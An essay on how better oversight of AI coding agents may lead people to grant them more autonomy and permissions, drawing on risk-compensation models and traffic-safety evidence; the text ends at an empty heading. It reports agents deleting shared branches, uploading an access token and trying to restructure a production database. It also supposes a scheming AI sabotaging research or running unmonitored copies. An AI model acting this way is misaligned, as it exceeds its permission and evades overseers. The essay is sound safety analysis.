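# When Better Oversight Leads to More Autonomy and Permissions for AI Agents

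## Agents, permissions and the question of wider use

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company database, to carry out tasks. Agents write and repair programs, answer customers' requests and look things up, sometimes for hours at a stretch. The developer chooses default settings for what an agent can access and which of its actions a person will review beforehand. The companies and individuals who use the agent decide the rest.

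In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced new oversight for their coding agents. Oversight here means any check, by a person or a machine, that can detect or stop an agent's harmful actions. Better oversight makes an agent safer at the work it already does. But people may respond by giving the agent longer unattended runs and access to systems that used to be off limits, and this wider use would offset some of the safety gain.

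Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, does not adopt one. It does contrast agents with chatbots. A chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code that it wrote, whereas an agent can run the code itself. Somebody therefore has to build a safety check for agents to replace the one that a chatbot's user provides, even if nobody planned it.

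### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice. The agent reads the files that handle payments and edits the faulty one. It runs a command to test the program, but the test fails because a software library is missing, so the agent connects to the network to download it. The new code must then replace the old code on the shop's servers, and someone must correct the double charges in the real database. Programmers call these live systems "production".

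Risk rises unevenly as an agent gains permissions. Reading a file changes nothing, but the file may contain a password. Edits inside the project are easy to reverse because programmers keep earlier versions. A command can do nearly anything the developer's account can. Network access can leak private data and expose the agent to hostile instructions, and a mistake in production affects customers immediately.

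*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of one approval system, lists accidents of this sort from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic attributes all of these to overeagerness, meaning that the model was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

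### Who approves what

Developers offer four main arrangements for such a task. Under manual approval, a person must approve most consequential actions before the agent takes them. In a sandbox, the computer's operating system limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. Under automated approval, a second AI model allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions. In bypass mode, the agent acts without any approval step.

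The table shows how the shop's bug fix would proceed under each of them. The sandbox column is based on the default settings of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes them. The other columns are based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes it.

| Step | Manual approval | Sandbox | Automated approval | Bypass mode |
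|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a project file | Person decides | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Run the tests | Person decides | Runs | Second model decides | Runs |
| Download a library | Person decides | Person decides | Second model decides | Runs |
| Change production | Person decides | Person decides | Second model blocks by default | Runs |

Under manual approval, a person judges each step as it comes up. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which launched an automated alternative, says this means a developer cannot start a large task and walk away. A less obvious problem is that somebody who has clicked "approve" eighty times may not read the eighty-first request.

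With a sandbox, the person mainly decides in advance where the boundary lies. The agent then works inside it without review and asks the person only when it needs to cross it, so the protection depends on how well the boundary is drawn. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing a broad address such as github.com can let data leak out. Anthropic's sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start, so the agent's built-in file-editing tools fall under the ordinary approval rules.

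Automated approval leaves a person very little to do while the agent works. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's internal use of a model that reviews actions at the sandbox boundary. Out of 10,000 actions in their illustrative snapshot, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for the other 720. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused seven, and in four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, leaving three interruptions. As a similar backstop, Claude Code goes back to asking the person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People can also still write fixed rules in advance and inspect the finished work.

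In bypass mode, a person can watch the agent, interrupt it and clean up afterwards. Claude Code still shows a few permission prompts, for example before a command that would delete the user's whole home directory. Anthropic tells users to run the mode only on isolated machines. OpenAI marks its equivalent setting, also called "yolo", as "not recommended".

### Autonomy, permissions and stakes

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person deciding or approving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) measures it by the user's remaining role. The paper illustrates five levels with the same request, which is to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The model, its tools and the computer stay the same at every level. The paper's example products date from June 2025.

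1. User as operator. The user plans the research and drives it. The agent helps on request, by suggesting search terms or summarizing a report, and takes no action that the user has not called for or approved. Microsoft Copilot is an example.
2. User as collaborator. The two draft a plan and divide the work, so that the agent might read the reports while the user analyzes the data. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, confusingly named Operator, belongs here.
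3. User as consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and comes to the user for expertise and preferences, such as which strand of the literature deserves a closer look. The user can pause it and ask for changes but cannot simply take the controls. Google's Gemini Deep Research works this way.
4. User as approver. The agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. Users may specify beforehand which actions require their consent. Feng and colleagues place the coding agent Devin at this level.
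5. User as observer. The agent makes every decision, from the research plan to the final report. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, and has no other means of involvement. Their examples are two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist.

Other researchers have used the scale. Staufer and colleagues, for instance, included a product in their index only if it reached at least level two. Researchers agree less about the top level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This is hard to reconcile with the two examples at level five unless one excludes research systems.

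The permission modes do not match these levels neatly. Bypass mode is close to the fifth, except that a user can still interrupt and redirect the agent. Automated approval is harder to place because Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI system, whereas autonomy as defined here depends only on the decisions that people make. Under the definition used here, moving approvals from a person to a second model raises the agent's autonomy, even if oversight also improves because the second model catches more dangerous actions than the person did.

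Permissions are separate from autonomy. They are the actions an agent can take and the systems it can use, as set by the software around it. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day, so it has high autonomy and hardly any permissions. Another agent might have a browser, a command line and a database but still consult its user at every turn. Codex has a separate control for each. Its sandbox mode sets what the agent can technically do, and its approval policy sets when the agent must ask. A developer can limit Codex to reading files and also tell it never to ask.

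Stakes are how much harm an action could do and how hard it would be to undo. The same permission can carry very different stakes, since deleting rows from a test copy of a database does little harm but deleting them from the real one could be disastrous. Stakes also do not necessarily rise with autonomy. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million agent actions for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while routine checks that a computer system was still running averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Because a model assigned these scores to single actions with little context, small differences mean little, but the gap between these two examples is large enough to be meaningful.

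Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) nonetheless argue, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, that risk to people rises as users give up control, and that developers should stop short of full autonomy, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people set in advance. Developers can foresee and block much of what an agent might do with a fixed set of functions, but they cannot do this for code that has not been written yet. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit that would justify the danger, and they favor semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

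Feng and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about inferring risk from the level of autonomy alone. An agent that can earn money by itself is about as risky as one that needs a user's approval to do so, if the user will approve with one click. The human control that Mitchell and colleagues want to preserve therefore has to be control that somebody exercises. Mitchell and colleagues also compare agents by how much control people give up, which does not settle what happens when people give up control because the monitoring has improved.

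### When better oversight leads to wider use

In the online shop example, the agent works during office hours on a test copy of the shop's systems and attempts ten dangerous actions a month. The shop's monitor has a miss rate of 20 per cent, so it lets through two of these a month. The team then buys a monitor that misses only 10 per cent. If nothing else had changed, one dangerous action a month would now get through.

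But the team is pleased with the new monitor, so it lets the agent work overnight and gives it access to the live order database for the first time. The agent now attempts thirty dangerous actions a month. Three get through and can damage real orders, so the shop is worse off even though the new monitor is twice as good as the old one.

These invented numbers illustrate the expansion effect, an increase in exposure caused by better oversight or reliability. Less extreme numbers would leave the shop safer than it started. Exposure is an agent's total opportunity to do harm, calculated as the number of its actions, times the fraction that are dangerous, times the harm each dangerous action could do. The expansion effect is a special case of what economists call risk compensation, the tendency to use a thing more dangerously once it has become safer. It can be sensible, because the shop may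 value the overnight work more than it minds the extra risk.

Developers say they want oversight to allow more autonomy. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review, OpenAI's automated approval system, "expands what Codex can do without human intervention". But if agents run unattended for longer after a new monitor is introduced, that does not prove the monitor caused the change.

Perhaps the shop's engineers were already running the agent overnight in bypass mode because they were sick of the prompts. If the new monitor leads them to switch to a mode with some checks, the agent is better guarded but no more autonomous. This is displacement, and there is reason to think it is common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that the software company Gusto adopted automated approval because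 permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypass mode too. Trębacz and colleagues make the same complaint about manual approval in Codex. Both companies have a product to promote, however, and displacement presents it in a favorable light. Anthropic's announcement also credits automated approval with letting Claude work alone for longer, which sounds like expansion. Displacement can describe some users and expansion others. Automated approval is a substantial improvement for someone coming from bypass mode, as Anthropic says in its engineering account, but arguably a step back for someone who had been checking every action with care.

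A more capable model can also widen use without any help from oversight, because people give it jobs that its predecessor couldn't finish. Anthropic looked for this effect in Claude Code with a rough measure, the length of the longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work. That length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, whereas capability alone should have produced a jump at each new model. This only suggests that something else contributed, since the length of a run also depends on the model's speed, the difficulty of the tasks and who is using the product. Capability and safety are also hard to separate. A model that makes fewer mistakes at the same work has become more reliable, and any extra use that results is part of the expansion effect. Extra use that results from an ability to do new kinds of work is not,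 but a new release usually brings both kinds of improvement.

Users may also give agents more autonomy simply because they are familiar with them. When manual approval was still Claude Code's default, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions the figure had passed 40 per cent. Some of this increase is probably trust that the agent had earned, some is users setting up the software as they prefer, and some may be habit. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which could just mean that most commands are harmless, but the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, so they are evidently able to refuse. Growing trust counts toward the expansion effect only if better oversight or reliability produced it, which excludes teams that would have relaxed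 their approvals anyway with the old monitor still in place.

Whether better oversight leads to wider use therefore depends on how what people let an agent do now compares with what the same people would have let it do had its oversight stayed the same. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because a usage log records only what people let the agent do under the oversight it actually had.

The comparison matters most to whoever must certify that an agent is safe to deploy. They usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It sets out what must be true for the system to count as safe, the reasons to believe it, and the limits of the conclusion.

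Do better monitoring, control and reliability lead people to give agents wider permissions, more autonomy and higher-stakes work? If so, how should a safety case account for the added exposure, given that its evidence comes from earlier, narrower use?

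## Economic models of safer systems and riskier use

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had offset most of the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, expressed the idea in a few lines of algebra. His example is an AI company whose system might cause an existential catastrophe, but he notes that the algebra applies to anyone who deploys something that could go badly wrong.

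### Trammell's model

In Trammell's model, people outside the company first do some amount of safety work, S. The company then chooses C, which combines how capable its AI is with how widely it deploys it. For an agent, a better monitor would raise S, and longer unattended runs or access to a live database would raise C. In reality, the company might also respond by cutting its own safety research, which economists call crowding out. Trammell leaves this out so that the company responds only through C.

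The probability of avoiding a catastrophe, which he calls survival, is

P = exp(−C/S),

where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. Nothing can go wrong at C = 0, so P is 1 there. Survival falls as C rises, and it falls more slowly when S is large. An easy way to read the formula is to treat C/S as the average number of catastrophes to expect, which makes exp(−C/S) the chance of having none.

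If there is a catastrophe, the company gets nothing. Otherwise it gets C + k. Trammell measures C by its benefit to the company, so one more unit of C adds one unit to the payoff by definition. The constant k is the value of not deploying at all, compared with a catastrophe. It is positive for anyone who would rather live without the AI than die from it. The company's expected payoff is

P × (C + k) = exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

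A small increase in C raises the payoff from survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and it lowers the probability of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The company should keep going until the two rates are equal, which happens when C + k = S. (Setting the derivative of the expected payoff to zero gives the same answer.) Its best choice is therefore

C = S − k,

or zero if S is smaller than k. Putting this back into the survival formula gives

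P = exp(−(S − k)/S) = exp(−(1 − k/S)).

S now appears only in the term k/S. If k is positive, more safety work shrinks that term, and survival becomes less likely.

The table works this out for k = 1. The last two columns put a ceiling of 3 on C.

| Safety work (S) | C without a ceiling | Survival | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
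| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

At S = 1, the company deploys nothing and there is no risk of catastrophe. If it doubles its safety work, it deploys one unit (C = 1), with a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it doubles its safety work again, it deploys more, and a catastrophe becomes more likely than not. If C had stayed at 1, the second doubling would have raised the probability of survival from 0.61 to 0.78.

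The company is acting sensibly, since its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89 over those three rows. But a catastrophe also harms people who get little of the benefit, and they would have preferred the first row.

The effect of safety work on survival depends on k. With k = 0, the company sets C equal to S, and survival is 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. With a negative k, the company would rather risk everything than go without the AI. It takes such large risks to begin with that safety work raises survival, though from a low base. With k = −1, going from S = 2 to S = 4 raises survival from 0.22 to 0.29. With a positive k, which Trammell thinks is more typical, safety work lowers survival.

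The version without a ceiling assumes that the company can always gain more by pushing further, which Trammell considers unrealistic. He uses aircraft as an example. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements led to more crashes because they made flying worthwhile. Once people were flying, however, flying recklessly could gain them little more than a slightly cheaper ticket, so later improvements made each flight much safer.

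The ceiling of 3 reproduces this pattern, with survival falling until S reaches 4 and rising afterwards. Survival returns to 0.61 at S = 6 and reaches 0.95 at about S = 58, but it never quite returns to 1, the level for the company that deployed nothing. Trammell finds a hard ceiling too abrupt because he expects people to respond at least slightly to any improvement.

The exact numbers also depend on the formula for survival. In a reply to a commenter, Trammell tries P = 1 − C²/S, under which small deployments do almost no harm. With k = 0, survival then stays at two-thirds instead of 0.37, and safety work still doesn't raise it.

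### Safety work as a discount

Trammell illustrates the result with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If a new farming method makes carrots cheaper, she will probably buy at least as many carrots as before. If she likes a fixed ratio in her stew, she will also spend some of the savings on potatoes. If she sees the two as much the same, she will buy fewer potatoes, because carrots are now the better deal.

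The company trades off deployment and survival in the same way. Doubling S lets it double C at the same P, so safety work reduces how much survival the company gives up when it deploys more. When k = 0, the company uses the whole gain to increase deployment, and survival stays the same. When k is positive, deployment and survival are closer substitutes, and the company increases deployment so much that survival falls.

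Some safety work does reduce how much must be given up for survival, but it has to help modest deployments more than ambitious ones. In the online shop's case, a quick way to undo the agent's edits to project files would protect work the agent already does, and would give the shop little reason to let it access the live order database. A monitor that is good at catching dangerous database commands might encourage the shop to grant that access. All else equal, Trammell recommends safety work that favors modest deployments, but acknowledges that there are other reasons to make the most powerful systems safer.

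So far the company has known exactly how safe it is. Suppose instead that it always acts as if S were twice its true value. It then chooses C = 2S − k, and with k = 1 and S = 2 its chance of survival is 0.22, compared with 0.61 for an accurate company. The effect of additional safety work still has the same sign as before. The strength of the compensation changes when the company misjudges how much each improvement adds. A company that believes doubling S cuts the danger to a quarter, when it only cuts it in half, will expand too much after every improvement, while one that underrates improvements will expand too little. Trammell concludes that the best safety work is work that people think is less effective than it is.

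Delays also help, because risk is lower between a safety improvement and the expansion that follows it. Drivers may take years to notice that their cars have become safer, whereas a developer can widen an agent's permissions by editing a settings file, although a large company's security department might take months to agree. The delay also makes the effect hard to measure, because a researcher who sees no expansion in the month after an improvement cannot conclude that none is coming. Because of the delays and the ceilings, Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most cases.

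### Who is holding back?

A commenter on Trammell's post objected that compensation requires "meaningful restraint". Companies can expand in response to safety work only if safety concerns were holding them back, and the commenter saw little sign of this in 2024. If developers will go as fast as they can regardless, safety work can't make them go faster, so it is simply good. The commenter added that much safety work gives developers a shared picture of the risks, which makes the most optimistic of them less likely to press ahead alone.

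Trammell mostly agreed. He edited his introduction to say that he did not know whether the effect was large for AI. He guessed that safety worries were barely constraining developers at the time but would constrain them more once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

The question is easier to investigate with agents because people write down the restrictions they place on them. A developer is holding back on a permission if she would grant it to an agent that was certain to do no harm. She may also refuse it because the agent is bad at the job, no task requires it, or a contract or law forbids it. Better oversight doesn't directly address these other reasons.

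A team can be at the ceiling in one respect and far below it in another. Engineers who run a coding agent in bypass mode on their laptops already let it act without approval. A monitor cannot make those sessions much more autonomous, so its effect there should be mostly good. But the same engineers may still keep the agent away from the production database because they fear what it would do. If so, Trammell's model predicts that a monitor would lead them to expand the agent's access there, where the stakes are much higher. Counting the approval prompts that the monitor eliminates would not detect this expansion.

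*Minimal Oversight* (2026) formalizes a policy under which organizations deliberately limit how much work they delegate to an AI system. For each class of task, the limit is a maximum share of the work, based on the evidence about the system. If a shop lets its agent handle up to 30 per cent of refunds and the agent already handles that many, better evidence will raise the limit and the agent's share will probably rise too. But if the agent handles only 10 per cent because few customers ask for refunds in the chat window, raising the limit won't change its share. Organizations with such a policy intend the expansion effect, and the important question is whether the evidence justifies the new limit.

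Better AI can also give organizations more reason to hold back from delegating decisions to it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 model by Athey and colleagues in which workers "fall asleep at the wheel", putting less effort into gathering information when an AI usually makes the decision. If the workers' knowledge is valuable, the organization may do best to leave the decision with people or invest less in the AI's reliability, even though the AI predicts better than they do. In Trammell's terms, alert people are part of S, and improving the AI can reduce that part.

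Gains in capability may have the opposite effect. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a reasonable but hurried developer who must trade safety against usefulness. If each gain in usefulness is worth less than the last, a developer with a more capable model can give up more usefulness for safety. For example, a team whose agent finishes the week's work by Tuesday can put up with a slow monitor. This reasoning is compatible with Trammell's, but it depends on the developer not having a competitor who would use the spare time to do more work.

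### When rivals respond

A company weighs its gains against its own risk of failure, and if it has a rival, it must also consider what happens if the rival is less careful. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model of this problem by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In the safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model, companies choose how much risk to accept in return for a more capable system. A safety breakthrough, which all of them learn of, lets them build safer systems at every level of performance, but each can also use it to push performance further and beat the others. This competition can leave everyone's systems as risky as they were before the breakthrough.

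The exception, as with the ceiling on C, is when companies are already at a performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety improvements then always reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation therefore concludes that safety research may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. Companies that care somewhat stay further back, and a small safety improvement may lead them to move closer, so only a large one is sure to help.

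Modeling Cooperation also doubts that safety improvements often raise total risk. In its model, this happens only if the improvement works equally well at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins, a combination which it called highly unlikely in practice in its announcement. Trammell's backfiring result relies on something close to the first assumption, since his S protects a huge deployment by the same proportion as a tiny one. Real monitors probably don't protect so evenly. A monitor that reliably spots a dangerous file deletion may be bad at judging a subtle change to a payments system. This weakens the case that better safety would raise total risk, but only if the people granting permissions know about the monitor's limits.

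*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rival states, does find reversals. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each can wait, deploy a cautious version or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster is the worst outcome for both, and losing the race is less bad. The draft uses "enmity" to mean how much a state minds losing.

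In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity between two states is fairly low and one of them leads. When the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster each time, both states wait, and they deploy only the cautious version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still waits, but states that are level deploy the most powerful version. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy it at every stage. A safety advance that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 per cent therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, because both states stop waiting and deploy the most powerful version. Further advances do reduce the danger, because the states cannot become any less cautious. Stafford and colleagues always pick the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several, so a safety advance can increase the danger even when the states coordinate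 well.

The jump is sudden partly because the states choose among only a few versions. Agent permissions often come in only a few levels too. An agent either has the password to the production database or does not, and a modest improvement in oversight can change whether it gets access.

Higher enmity makes every race more dangerous, but it also makes safety research more likely to help, since bitter rivals deploy their riskiest technology whether or not it becomes safer. Most companies that use agents are not such bitter rivals. An online shop would rather lose some sales to a competitor than lose its order records, which puts it closer to the cautious states whose behavior a small safety improvement can change. The comparison is loose because the draft is about disasters that hurt both sides, but Stafford and colleagues report that their main results also hold when a disaster harms only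 the state that caused it, which is closer to the shop's situation.

They draw two lessons for weapons researchers. It may be better to delay sharing a safety advance until it is large enough to reduce risk substantially, and it may be better to make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it over a riskier one. They are thinking of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have refrained from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. Partial progress might lead those powers to believe the weapons are safe enough when they are not.

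Cheaper computing power can also reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows with the computing power used for it, raised to the power β, and safety grows with its own share, raised to the power α. Safety also becomes harder to achieve as performance improves, at a rate θ. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes everyone less safe when θ is greater than α/β.

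For example, suppose α and β are 0.5, θ is 2, and a developer quadruples its spending on both safety and performance. Performance doubles. The extra safety spending alone would double the odds of avoiding a disaster, but the doubled performance divides them by four, halving them overall. Odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1, so the chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 80 to 67 per cent. The developer could shift more of its spending to safety, but it would fall behind its competitors. If θ were 0.5, the same increase in spending would improve safety. With agents, cheap computing lets developers afford more monitoring but also more agents to monitor, and the effect on safety depends on which becomes harder faster.

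Jensen and colleagues also find that a small subsidy that makes computing cheaper for only one developer can reduce safety, but a sufficiently large one makes disaster very unlikely, because the favored developer can be careful once its rivals cannot compete. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, so the winner gains nothing from performing even better. They reached all of these results by solving the model numerically at many settings, so the results are patterns that have not been proved to hold in general.

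Some evidence suggests that real people behave like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Taste for risk alone did not explain their choices. The finding fits Stafford and colleagues' frustrated laggard, a player that cuts corners because it has no other way to win. The finding concerns position in a race, so it does not show how players react when the unsafe option becomes safer.

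Rules could in principle stop the expansion by capping C directly, but their effect depends on whom they bind. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a creator of general-purpose AI and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use, as a company might adapt a coding agent to its own systems. A weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance together, because each can count on the other to do its part.

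### Is a later failure a worse one?

The models above describe how people respond to safety. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can be harmful even if nobody becomes more reckless. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a fall that would break a few bones into one that kills her.

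The argument has four premises. An AI system will eventually fail, where failure means something like an event that kills at least 10,000 people. The more powerful the system is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. Safety measures raise the system's expected power at its first failure. Finally, one should not do what one expects to make things worse. It follows that one should not provide the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilizing surgical instruments, because clean scalpels do not grow more dangerous over time.

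Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than danger grows and so prevent the fall. They argue that safety depends on fallible people and physical devices. It also requires precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. And if safety and danger stay roughly level, danger will eventually pull ahead by chance for a while, at a time when the system is very powerful.

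A better reply is to count every failure, not just the first. Suppose an agent gains permissions every month, so that a failure costs $1,000 in the first month and $1,000 more each month after that. With a 10 per cent chance of failure each month, the expected total damage over the first twenty months is $21,000. A better monitor that halves the chance of failure cuts this to $10,500, even though the first failure comes on average in month twenty instead of month ten and costs $20,000 instead of $10,000. The shop should buy the monitor, as long as it can recover from each failure and would have kept adding permissions either way.

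Cappelen and colleagues consider a version of this reply. In their example, someone plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. It should be saved, even though the first successful attack will then destroy the town instead. They answer that with AI the later disasters are not certain, and that losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself. They accept that the overall effect is then complicated. Appealing to failures that nobody recovers from does not fully defend their argument either. They concede in a footnote that if there is a maximum amount of damage, a climber who is already high enough to die from a fall loses nothing by going higher.

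The models also allow for measures that reduce the damage from a failure. Backups, for example, help agents take on more and limit the damage when they fail. The simplest defense may be to keep an agent's permissions fixed, because a later failure then does no more damage than an earlier one. For agents with limited permissions, the argument is therefore mainly a reason not to let those permissions grow automatically while nothing goes wrong.

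### Losing the warnings

*AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (Kulveit, 2025) is mainly about whether society gets to learn from smaller accidents before a catastrophe. AI control is the effort to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are trying to. Kulveit presents his argument as a guess. Governments and other institutions are hard to overthrow, so in most cases where control measures would stop a hostile AI, society would have stopped it anyway after some damage. That damage would have been a warning. If control prevents moderate accidents, society may see only trivial incidents until it suddenly faces a catastrophe.

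In the comments he compares this to a dam that holds back the one-year, five-year and ten-year floods, but not the fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so the fifty-year flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. The new houses connect this argument to risk compensation, because they are added exposure. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the same concern about using AI systems to monitor agents. If the monitoring leads people to trust and rely on agents more, a failure could have wide and lasting effects.

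One commenter replied that looking for dangerous behavior is a better way to get evidence of it than waiting for an accident. An AI competent enough to be a serious threat would probably avoid causing visible damage until it had a good chance of success. It might sabotage research inside the company or run an unmonitored copy of itself, and the public would see neither. If control did not catch these attempts, nobody would notice them, so control does not deprive anyone of a warning.

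Kulveit answered that it matters who catches the attempt. He expects a company that stops one to announce vaguely that its safety systems worked as designed, and he doubts that it would shut the model down. He argued that aviation became safe because people died in public and governments had to act. His AI example is Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which alarmed people outside the industry. With proper control, he argued, they would never have seen it. The commenter did not think Sydney had achieved much. Another commenter objected that it is wrong to let people walk into a disaster because one expects them to misuse their safety. Kulveit said he was not asking anyone to create accidents deliberately.

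The reply about invisible failures seems right for a scheming AI, but not for everyday agent accidents. When an agent deletes customers' orders by mistake, everyone notices, so a monitor that blocks the deletion also removes a warning. By reading about the blocked attempts, the team can still learn what it would have learned from an accident, without losing any orders. But if the monitor blocks forty such deletions in a month and the team sees only a dashboard with no incidents, the team will think the agent is safer than it is and may give it more to do.

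## What happened when other technologies became safer

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from road traffic, and researchers have disagreed about the size of the effect since Peltzman's 1975 study. Aviation is a different case because regulators deliberately allowed riskier use as the equipment improved.

### Car safety rules and seat belts

In the 1960s the US government began requiring new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes how Peltzman tested the effect of these rules. He used data from before the rules to relate deaths to income, speed, alcohol, the number of young drivers and a few other factors, then used those factors to project what the death rate would have been without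 the rules. He found no sign that the rules had lowered the death rate. Deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and more accidents damaged property, as one would expect if people in safer cars drove more aggressively.

Peltzman found a full offset, concluding that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). The abstract of his *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) has the milder phrase "some increase in driver risk-taking".

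Peltzman's result depends heavily on his forecast of deaths without the rules. If that forecast was a few per cent too low, a real reduction in deaths would not show up. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that Peltzman worked from trends in published death figures, while several other researchers had found that belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. National totals also mix cars that met the standards with older ones that did not. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) avoids this problem by using data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, adjusted for the type and age of vehicle. It links the standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths. Regulated cars were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists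 and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

In a 1984 study that Vrolix also reviews, Crandall and Graham kept Peltzman's general approach but extended the data to 1981 and added factors such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside the cars.

Seat-belt laws allow a better test because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Seat belts protect only the people wearing them, so if belts make people drive carelessly, deaths outside the car should rise.

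Cohen and Einav found that seat belts clearly saved lives inside the car and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside it. States with more belt use had more deaths inside cars, probably because people buckle up where the roads are dangerous. To correct for this, Cohen and Einav looked at changes within each state and used seat belt laws, whose timing depended mostly on state politics, to isolate the part of belt use that dangerous roads had not caused. When they repeated the methods of some earlier studies that had reported compensation, they got similar results, which disappeared once they made the correction.

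They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. The federal government's figure was 5,536. The gap could mean that drivers did compensate somewhat for wearing belts by driving less carefully. A count of pedestrian deaths would not detect this if the careless driving mainly killed the drivers themselves. The government's estimate may also have been too optimistic.

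*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and added 22 more years of data. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 per cent, and in most versions of the analysis deaths outside cars did not change. But when the analysis gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose in three of four versions in states that moved to this stricter enforcement from a weaker law. The seat-belt evidence therefore best supports little or no offset, with some doubt that the offset is zero.

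### Brakes, cruise control and racing

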